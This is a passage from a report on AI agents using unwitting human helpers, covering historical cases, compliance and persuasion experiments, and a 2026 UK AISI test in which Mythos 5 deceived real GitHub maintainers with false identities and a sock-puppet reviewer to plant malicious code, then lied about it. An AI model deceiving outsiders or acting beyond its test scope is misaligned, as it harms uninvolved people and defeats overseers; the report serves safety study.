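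In February, Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that anyone was moderating the site. Jobs that openly asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for their full run, and some of the problematic jobs carried the platform's "certified" badge. Mehta and Deshkumar recommended limits on how fast an account can post, accurate labels and a requirement that a person approve risky jobs.

RentAHuman now has some controls. In July, API Evangelist listed nine limits on how often software can use the platform, along with controls on spending from an account's wallet. According to the documentation on Pkg Stats, accounts must be verified before they can create additional access keys. The platform also excludes some countries. The Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary learned during registration that jobs were not available in Iran. The MCP documentation does not mention any review of a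 job's tasks before it is posted.

Sazabi, whose software connects AI agents to RentAHuman, lets customers switch off individual tools or make the connection read-only. An agent with a read-only connection can still search for workers, but a person has to do the hiring.

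## Human organisers who used unwitting helpers

Human planners have used helpers who did not know the whole plan in operations ranging from a killing with two helpers to a weapons programme that employed more than half a million people. These operations are better evidence of how well the method works than RentAHuman's listings, because courts and historians have since examined who knew what.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

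On 13 February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur's airport smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died on the way to hospital. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they had thought they were taking part in a prank for a hidden-camera show.

According to their lawyers, separate teams of North Korean men posing as Japanese and Chinese handled the two women. A bar owner in Hanoi told Vietnamese police that one of the men had offered her an acting job in December 2016. She turned it down and introduced him to Huong. A scout recruited Aisyah the following month.

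Both women then practised on strangers. Aisyah told the South China Morning Post that she would go up behind people in Kuala Lumpur and smear baby oil on their faces while a crew filmed from a distance. She earned 500 ringgit, about $119, each time. According to the defence, she had done this at least ten times before the killing, and Huong had done it four times. Nobody had been harmed, so they had some reason to expect the next prank to be harmless too.

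The trial judge, Azmi Ariffin, did not believe them, and in August 2018 he ruled that they had a case to answer. *Women's Trial in Kim Jong Nam Killing Heads to Defense Phase* (Ng, 2018) reports that he inferred an intention to kill from the way the women had aimed for Kim's eyes and then hurried to separate bathrooms to wash their hands. The Independent adds that he saw no hidden film crew and no attempt to let Kim in on the joke. But in the earlier pranks the women had apologised and run off, so leaving without explaining the joke may not have struck them as odd. The defence also pointed out that Huong had touched her hair before washing her hands, and showed footage of her putting her arms around a stranger's neck at Hanoi's airport eleven days before the killing.

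No court decided what the women knew. In March 2019, after a request from the Indonesian government, prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah and she went home. They refused to do the same for Huong, but later let her plead guilty to causing hurt by dangerous weapons. DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) reports that she was sentenced to three years and four months, including time already served, and was due for release that May. The Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* attributes the outcome to diplomacy, so the outcome is weak evidence that the women were duped, although they may well have been.

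The airport's cameras exposed the operation by recording the attack, and police arrested Huong there two days later. According to Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018), the footage also showed four North Korean men at the scene, and the judge said it revealed their "meticulous planning". The men had left the country by the time police named them, and the women knew them only by code names. Interpol issued notices for the men's arrest, but no organiser has stood trial.

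It took at least four organisers and several weeks of preparation to get two helpers to carry out one attack. Few planners could commit that many people and that much time to every step of a larger plan.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, used far more unwitting helpers. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* says that well over 600,000 people worked on it, including janitors and security guards. The historian Alex Wellerstein used a once-secret personnel report to calculate that about one American in 250 had worked on the bomb (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2013). Many of them did not stay long. The workforce peaked at 125,310, according to the company blog UEW Health.

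Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making. The Army's policy was to tell each person only what their job required, which it called compartmentalisation. Workers wore badges that showed their level of clearance, according to the Nuclear Museum. Construction workers, metalworkers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges. Leading scientists and engineers wore white ones and usually knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Many of the others found out when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It is uncertain how many knew beforehand, but they were clearly a small minority.

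Keeping the Manhattan Project secret took the resources of a state at war. The government built towns for the workers and their families and kept the towns off maps. By the end of the war, 75,000 people lived at Oak Ridge and 50,000 at Hanford, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*. UEW Health reports that the FBI at one point added 400,000 file cards a month to its archives while checking people's backgrounds. According to a history of the project's security hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the project's rapid growth weakened the existing protections, so the Army reorganised and expanded them.

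The United States revealed the Manhattan Project in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had learned of it earlier, partly from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who knew what he was helping to build. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in 1950. Compartmentalisation limited what most workers could give away, but it could do little to prevent leaks by people who needed to know the project's purpose. The plan itself was lawful, and nobody faced punishment for it.

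Unlike Aisyah and Huong, workers on the project also usually knew that they were not being told everything. They worked behind fences in wartime, and many would presumably have stayed if they had known the purpose. The project therefore shows that a great many people will do a job without being told what it is for, but it is much weaker evidence that a planner could get them to do something they would have refused to do.

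### Money mules

A money mule receives stolen money in their own bank account and passes it on, often to another country, for a commission. The money typically comes from online scams such as phishing, fake holiday rentals and investment fraud, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reports that recruiters usually look for students, the unemployed, people in financial trouble and newcomers to a country. Recruiters may approach someone directly or advertise what looks like a real job.

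Since 2016, police forces and banks have jointly run the European Money Mule Action, an operation against money mules. The European Banking Federation reports three years of the operation's results in *EMMA 7 press release* (2021), *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*, which covers 2023.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | People arrested |
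|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

Two of these titles describe everyone arrested as a mule, but the text of the announcements refers only to "individuals", who could include recruiters. Even if everyone arrested was a mule, police arrested fewer than one in ten of the mules they identified in 2021 and 2023, and about 28% in 2022. Some of the mules who were not arrested may have been unaware of the crime, but police may also have lacked evidence or decided that a warning was enough.

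The operation identified 57 mules for every recruiter in 2021 and 23 in 2023. One recruiter can manage dozens of mules, so there are fewer recruiters to find, and these ratios don't show that recruiters are that much better at avoiding the police. The Brussels Times' *Worldwide crackdown on money laundering ‘mules’* probably combines two separate figures when it reports that recruiters made up 227 of the 422 people arrested in 2020, more than half. Later announcements count recruiters separately from arrests.

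Mules are relatively easy to trace because the accounts are in their names. When a victim reports a fraud, the bank can see which account received the money. That bank may not know where the money went next, so the operation relies on banks and police sharing information. In 2021, this sharing led to reports of 7,000 fraudulent transactions and 2,503 new investigations.

It is much less clear how many mules are unaware of the crime. Europol, the EU's police agency, said in 2020 that recruits were "often" unwitting, but did not say what share. A reliable figure would be hard to get, because mules who are caught have a reason to deny knowing anything, and investigators cannot question those they never find. OCCRP notes that recruits may be unaware that they are helping criminals even when they take part willingly. They know that a stranger is paying them to move money that isn't theirs. Some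 will have believed a false explanation, and others probably chose not to ask.

### Sabotage by recruits hired online

Since 2024, European courts have tried people whom Russian handlers, or their go-betweens, recruited for sabotage. Russia denies involvement. *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the Central Criminal Court's sentencing remarks on an arson attack in London, gives the most detailed account of what the recruits knew.

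On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in east London that sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The fire caused about £1.3 million in damage. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, had taken the job from contacts on the messaging app Telegram who worked for the Wagner Group, a Russian military organisation. He offered it to an online acquaintance, Jake Reeves, who recruited a friend, Nii Mensah. Mensah recruited two more men, one of whom found a driver.

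| Person | Part in the attack | What they knew that night | Time in custody for the arson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Took the job from Wagner | The target and the purpose | 9 years |
| Jake Reeves | Recruited Mensah | That it was arson | 9 years |
| Nii Mensah | Led the group and filmed the fire | That it was arson | 9 years |
| Jakeem Rose | Lit the fire | That it was arson | 8 years |
| Ugnius Asmena | Found the driver and stayed in the car | That it was arson | 7 years |
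| The driver | Drove the group there and back | The prosecution could not prove knowing involvement | Acquitted |

The prosecution accepted that everyone except Earl learned the purpose only afterwards. The defence argued that the court should therefore not treat the other men's crime as connected to terrorism. The judge disagreed and compared the men to a burglar who agrees to steal a locked case without knowing or much caring what is in it. If the case turns out to hold medicine for a gravely ill person, the theft is more serious, because the burglar took that risk. She accepted that the men's ignorance reduced their blame, but they still received long sentences.

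Earl's nine-year sentence for the arson is not directly comparable with Mensah's, because Earl pleaded guilty to the full charge and Mensah went to trial. Earl's other crimes, which included planning attacks on a Russian dissident's businesses in Mayfair, brought his total to 17 years. Reeves received 12 years in all, three of them for agreeing to take Wagner's money once he knew where it came from.

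The men's behaviour after the fire suggests that the plan did not depend on their ignorance. Even after Reeves and Mensah knew who was behind it, they were prepared to discuss the Mayfair attacks. The judge accepted that Reeves may only have been trying to get the money he felt Earl owed him, but Reeves did send Mensah a video of an explosive device. She found that Mensah had been willing to do similar work again for money.

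The pay was poor. Reeves said he had expected £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, though there is no evidence that Mensah received any of it. According to the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*, Earl was supposed to get £9,000, but his handler cut the fee because Earl had gone ahead early without approval. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000.

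Cameras at the warehouse recorded the fire being lit, and Mensah streamed it live to Earl. The Crown Prosecution Service used the men's messages to prove that another of Earl's contacts, Ashton Evans, had known about the plans and failed to report them. The judge pointed out that the Russians who commissioned the attack never had to enter the country or risk arrest.

The helpers' task looked much more innocent in a case that a Stuttgart court decided on 18 August 2026. Three Ukrainian men had sent two parcels of car parts with GPS trackers from Germany to Ukraine. According to *Indictment Filed for Conspiracy to Commit Arson and Espionage for Sabotage Purposes* (2026), from the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, the purpose was to learn the delivery company's routes so that later parcels could catch fire on the way. The court found that a 30-year-old named in the indictment as Yevhen B.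 had organised the shipment for an acquaintance in Russian-occupied Mariupol, and that a Russian state body was behind it.

A German court convicted a Ukrainian man of spying for the purposes of sabotage but acquitted the two men he had brought in, because prosecutors could not prove that they knew about the sabotage plot (Muller, 2026, *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russia parcel plot*). The men in the London case could see that setting a building on fire was a crime, but posting car parts is normally legal, so the German prosecutors needed other evidence of what the two helpers knew.

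Yevhen B. was sentenced to one year and three months but was released because he had already spent that long in detention (Fornusek, 2026, *German court convicts Ukrainian man in alleged Russian sabotage plot*). The acquitted men had spent fifteen months under suspicion. A lawyer for one of them told Blasshofer and Reichert that the case would probably ruin his client's future in Ukraine (2026, *German court convicts Ukrainian man over parcel bomb plot tied to Russia*). The test shipments seem to have exposed the plot. Particle.news' *German Prosecutors Charge Third Suspect in Alleged Russian-Directed Parcel Sabotage Plot*, a brief news summary, says that the active trackers drew the attention of police and domestic intelligence.

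Other recruits have said they were only after money. Serhii S., tried in the Polish city of Wroclaw for planning arson, admitted a financial motive but said he had never intended to start any fires. According to ThePrint, the court had earlier rejected a proposed three-year sentence as too mild. In 2025 it gave him eight years. A court in Kyiv sentenced an unemployed man who had looked for "easy money" on Telegram to 15 years for two arson attacks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian agent who set fires in Kyiv receives 15-year prison sentence* (2026). The Security Service of Ukraine describes a similar recruit who burned railway equipment there in November 2024. Police caught him within hours, but the people who gave the order were still at large when the court convicted him. Anyone paid to do this in wartime Kyiv probably had some idea whom it would help.

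There is no reliable count of these recruits across Europe. One pro-Wagner Telegram channel that advertised for them had more than 500,000 subscribers. Lithuania's former foreign minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, told CNN that Russia easily replaces anyone the police catch.

### Who gets caught, and how much they knew

In the killing of Kim Jong-nam and the sabotage cases, most of the people on trial had carried out the plans or recruited others nearby, while those who gave the orders were in another country. A helper has to appear on camera, hand over a parcel or use a bank account in their own name, but a planner can avoid all of these.

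The planners were probably protected because they were out of reach, not because their helpers were ignorant of the plan. Courts and prosecutors still linked these operations to North Koreans or to Russian state bodies. Earl was within reach. He knew the purpose and never went near the warehouse, but police arrested him on 10 April 2024, before any of the men he had hired. Rose, who lit the fire, remained free until August.

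Court records are also a poor guide to how often the method works, because they exist only when someone was caught. If a helper photographed a building for a stranger in 2024 and nobody connected the picture to a crime, there was no trial. Helpers and planners could both be detected much less often than these cases suggest.

Complete ignorance is rare in these records and difficult to prove. Aisyah, Huong, the London driver and the two men in Stuttgart may have had no idea what they were doing, but an acquittal or a dropped charge does not prove that. The men who burned the warehouse knew they were committing a crime but did not find out why someone wanted it done. Many money mules probably fall in between, and their ignorance is partly a choice. The legal term for suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation is wilful blindness.

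Deceiving someone completely took far more work than paying someone who would not ask questions. Wagner's contacts needed no cover story for the men in London, but they relied on Earl to find people willing to commit arson at short notice. An AI agent could take over some of that recruiting. There might then be no middleman like Earl to arrest, so police would have to trace the agent's user.

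## Experiments on whether people comply with requests from AI

Most paid errands need no persuasion. A client who wants a photograph of a shopfront only has to find someone who wants the money, and the typical job on RentAHuman in February 2026 had 29 applicants. A planner who divides the work into ordinary errands may therefore rarely need to persuade anyone. Persuasion becomes important when a request is odd or risky, or when the worker asks questions, as the TaskRabbit worker did before GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. Most experiments on AI and compliance test deception or persuasion, so they are better evidence about odd requests than about ordinary errands.

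### Dull work with a machine in charge

Researchers at SWPS University in Poland gave people a very dull job, changing file extensions one by one, while a person or a humanoid robot supervised. If someone paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to continue. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance under human and humanoid robot supervision* reports obedience of 63% under the robot and 75% under the person.

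People also worked more slowly for the robot. SWPS University reports that participants processed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under a human, and took an average of 82 seconds per file instead of 23. These averages are hard to reconcile, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours. A few very slow participants probably raised the average time per file.

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* describes two experiments in which a robot coach asked people to keep practising a task after they had said they wanted to stop. Most continued and worked diligently, although a human coach persuaded more people to continue. The robot's physical presence had a fairly weak effect, which suggests that an AI agent doesn't lose much authority by communicating only through messages on a screen.

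The people in these studies wanted to stop and had little reason to continue except the request itself. A freelancer, by contrast, gets a fee for finishing an errand, so the figures probably understate how readily people would do ordinary work for an AI client.

Persuading people to do dull work seems to be much less effective than paying them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), participants could raise money for a campaign group by clicking a screen up to 100 times. Those who had first talked with an AI that argued for the group's petition clicked an average of 2.3 more times than those who had talked with an AI about a neutral topic. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty, one of eight, was excluded.

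### An order from a voice on the telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the best-known experiment on obeying an unseen stranger, from 1966. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling had a researcher telephone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. The caller introduced himself as Dr Smith, whom none of them had met, and asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten.

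The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Hospital rules forbade nurses to give medicine on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Smith, the caller, said he was in a hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, and were stopped by a hidden observer.

About half of the 21 had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed and assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. When the researchers described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse. People therefore predict poorly how they would respond to a strange request, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

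Later researchers found much less obedience under different conditions. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses had heard of, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the dose. Because Rank and Jacobson changed these three conditions at once, nobody can tell which one reduced obedience. In a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, someone playing a senior doctor gave 48 medical teams a wrong drug order during a simulated emergency, and 24 teams followed it.

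An AI agent hiring a stranger does not have a doctor's rank. A worker who turns it down loses a fee, while a nurse who refused a doctor in the 1960s could expect the doctor to make her life difficult. But a person on an errand usually has no colleague to ask and may know as little about the job as the nurses knew about Astroten. An AI agent can also use someone else's authority, as in the sealed-bid example, where the script named the auctioneer as its source.

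Also in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. They telephoned women in California and asked them a few questions about the soap they used. A few days later they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours listing everything in the women's cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the first questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received only the large request.

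A planner could escalate its requests gradually, starting a worker on harmless errands. The organisers of Kim Jong-nam's killing had the two women practise pranks on strangers first, although the women said in their defence that they did not know the last request was any larger. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested eight strategies an AI could use to get people to sign a petition, including one called commitment escalation, which draws on a similar idea. All eight increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, and commitment escalation increased it by 20.6.

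### Deception by email, telephone and chat

Phishing emails pose as legitimate messages to get people to click a link or give away information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent such emails to 101 people recruited around universities. The participants expected marketing emails that reflected their interests. Of those sent an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 54% for emails written by an AI. When a person checked and sometimes corrected the AI's emails, 56% clicked.

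With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten or even twenty percentage points between the AI and the experts. The difference in cost is clearer. The AI tool researched each recipient and wrote a personal email for about four cents, while the researchers needed 34 minutes to do the same by hand. The models they used are now several generations old.

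Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, describe a test they ran with Reuters journalists on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link in at least one AI-written email. The researchers sent 268 emails, so fewer than one in twenty succeeded.

Older people are not necessarily harder to fool than students. The one email that Heiding and Lermen print is a general offer of free coffee, while the AI's emails in 2024 referred to the recipient's own work. The volunteers also knew they were in a study of emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful. Nobody received an email written by a person, so the test does not show whether AI made the emails more effective. Emails from Meta's model accounted for eight of the twelve clicks, but the emails also differed in content, and the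 free coffee may have mattered more than the model.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an AI system that holds spoken conversations and used it to call 240 people who were playing employees of an invented company. Overall, 52% gave away information they were supposed to protect. The rate was 77% among people who had received no warning about such calls and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning.

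The information was fictitious, so the participants lost nothing by giving it away, and the rates would probably be lower with real secrets. But the warnings more than halved the rate, and a marketplace could warn its workers similarly. Deciding what to warn them about would be harder, since an errand in a divided plan may contain nothing suspicious. A more recent study of scam calls, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), tested whether listeners could recognise synthetic voices, but the recordings contained no requests for them to act on.

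*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would comply with a request from an AI they believed was human. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one an AI instructed to deny that it was one. Participants believed both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46% of participants (about ten people) complied with the AI's request, and 18% (about four) complied with the human's.

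The difference rests on only six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and experienced swindlers might have done better. Still, participants sent most of their messages to the AI and reported trusting it more.

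Some participants became suspicious. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write the replies, and believed the partner's answer that he was typing between work projects. Like GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker, this explanation was ordinary and hard for the other person to check.

### Persuasion when someone hesitates

A worker who hesitates may want reasons. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,242 people to test how well an AI supplies them. Some people took a quiz with two possible answers to each question and earned money for correct ones. Others earned money by persuading the quiz takers to choose a particular answer, right or wrong. In part of the experiment, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the persuading instead.

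Quiz takers chose the answer they were urged to choose 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was. When that answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human. Some people would have picked the wrong answer without any help, so these last two rates overstate how many people the persuaders misled. The ten-point gap between Claude and the humans is better evidence of Claude's influence.

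Unlike the human persuaders, Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. This could limit an AI agent that depends on one worker for a long time, but an agent that hires a new person for every step would avoid the problem.

Developers can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions to the model by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model had less effect. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

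These experiments left open whether an AI could outperform skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups, including international debating champions. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat, in percentage points.

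| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came largely from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. A worker asking about an errand would find a 300-word answer strange, so an AI agent that wrote like a normal client would probably lose much of this advantage. It would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and therefore more persuasive than most clients.

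Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. This suggests that a worker who asks what a job is for may not notice if the reason given is false.

Among participants whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections, but less reassuring about AI systems that persuade people to carry out tasks, because a worker needs to stay persuaded only until the task is done.

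Another part of the same study measured actions rather than opinions. Participants could give any portion of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. In the petition experiments, people had to enter their real name and email address to sign. An AI conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

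Across 15 combinations of models and instructions, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much the conversations changed people's opinions and how much they increased signing. Giving people information about the issue was the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A worker who has applied for a job is similarly already inclined to do it.

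Signing a petition takes little effort, part of a £1 bonus is little money to give away, and the participants were paid to stay in the conversation. Results in this field also vary a lot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AI was at least as persuasive as people in some studies and less persuasive in others, and attributes much of the variation to context.

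### Questionable instructions from an AI

In most of the deception studies, people did not know they were dealing with an AI. People who do know might be more willing to refuse, and several researchers have tested this with AI supervisors and advisers.

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s by having a robot give the orders. In Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to someone else. Science in Poland reports that obedience was very high both to the robot and to a human professor, with 90% of participants pressing all ten buttons. Each group had only 20 people, so the study could have detected only a large difference between the two.

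Lanz, Briker and Gerpott found that employees "adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors", according to the title of their 2024 article, which is cited in the review *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025). This might suggest that people judge more carefully when a machine tells them to do something wrong.

But people also seem to follow an AI supervisor less than a human one when it recommends something good. *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,642 participants. In the first, people imagined working for a company and decided how many hours a year they would volunteer for environmental work. They then received an email from either "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300" recommending 416 hours, and could change their answer.

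Xu and colleagues measured compliance as the share of the distance to the recommendation that a person moved:

compliance = (final hours − initial hours) / (416 − initial hours)

Someone who first offered 100 hours and then raised this to 258 would score 0.5. The average was 0.67 for the human manager and 0.34 for the algorithm. Scores in the algorithm's group varied widely, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjusting for age, gender and familiarity with AI. In a second experiment, about walking for charity, the averages were 0.64 for the human and 0.45 for the algorithm. Participants in both experiments only imagined doing the jobs.

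Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to people worrying less about what an AI thinks of them. Together with the article by Lanz and colleagues, this suggests that an AI supervisor has less authority in general, for good and bad instructions alike. That would offer some protection against a harmful request, but not because people were especially suspicious of it.

People may follow an AI as readily as a human when it gives advice and has no formal authority. In the experiment in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people followed advice that encouraged dishonesty as readily when an AI had written it as when a human had, and telling them that an AI had written it made no difference. AI-written advice to be honest did not make people more honest. The researchers suggest that people adopt an AI's advice when it fits what they already want. They screened all the advice for quality, so participants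 did not see the AI's weaker attempts.

An errand posted on a marketplace is probably more like this advice than like an order from a boss, because the worker chooses whether to take it and wants the fee. Workers can also be more cautious towards an AI only if they know one is involved, and in February they could not tell that from RentAHuman's labels.

### Whether paid workers refuse

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* provides the clearest evidence of refusal. Participants wrote instructions for a task in which cheating was possible, and the researchers gave the instructions to both people and AI models. The people earned money for following them, and nearly all complied with requests to be honest. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, the AI models overwhelmingly complied, but people were much more likely to refuse and do the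 task honestly.

So some people will give up money rather than do something they can see is wrong, and a planner who replaced them with software might get fewer refusals. But these workers knew what they were being asked to do, while the photographer in the sealed-bid example is not asked to do anything visibly wrong.

A worker in that position can ask what the pictures are for. The phishing and persuasion experiments cannot show how many would ask, because nobody in them was deciding whether to accept a job. A direct test would offer people paid errands, some odder than others, give a reason for some of them, and count how many people ask about the purpose and how many decline. Of the experiments described here, Hofling's came closest, because his subjects were at work and did not know about the study. Only one of the 22 nurses asked who the caller was and why he was on the ward.

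## Incidents of 2026 in which AI agents reached outside people

In July 2026, AI agents in two tests contacted people outside the tests. One agent tried to trick software developers into accepting malicious code, and another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Unlike the participants in the compliance experiments, these people had not volunteered.

In a full example of an AI agent acting through unwitting participants, the agent would coordinate several people whose steps serve an overall plan, and at least one of them would carry out a step without knowing its purpose. Neither July incident meets all of these conditions. The attack on the developers involved a plan, but it failed because the developers did not cooperate.

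### An attempt to plant malicious code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In late July it had AI agents try to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. Nobody told the agents not to deceive outside people, because AISI had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models that developers had already trained to behave well.

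In the most serious run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, for words related to its task. It found a real project, whose maintainers were real people who decide which changes to accept, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people use.

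The AI agent submitted its code as an ordinary bug fix and emailed both maintainers under invented names. It also used a second GitHub account to comment as another programmer who had checked the code and found it safe. The agent planned to post this comment a few minutes after its own reply so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of the model's reasoning on the blog of Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduces parts of AISI's technical report there.

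Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that a GitHub user outside the project became suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer. The AI agent was briefly able to run commands inside that environment, but it did not get out or obtain any passwords. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent denied doing anything wrong, then swapped in a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

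The maintainer never accepted the code. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching it, though Socket's account suggests the outsider raised the alarm. The AI agent had also sent five file transfers under false sender names. Two contained malicious code, and the agent used the other three to urge the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them.

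AISI discovered the attack on the morning of 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. It stopped every run within about an hour, but by then the attack had been going on for more than a day. The model had sent its messages to people directly, whereas in the TaskRabbit test of 2023 a researcher had to type GPT-4's lie into the chat.

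AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the AI agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and no cyber filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so differently from the other models.

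Nine in 43 is not a reliable rate for Mythos 5, however, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some AI agents found accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### What the AI agent believed about the maintainers

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation at AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

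During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took such a summary from just before the AI agent submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 then continued the task, with a simulator in place of the internet. The researchers also asked the model directly whether the attack was within the scope of the test and whether it would harm anyone real.

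With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that told it in capital letters not to attack. This prohibition worked much better than evidence, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", which means reaching a conclusion because it allows the work to continue. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses that assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

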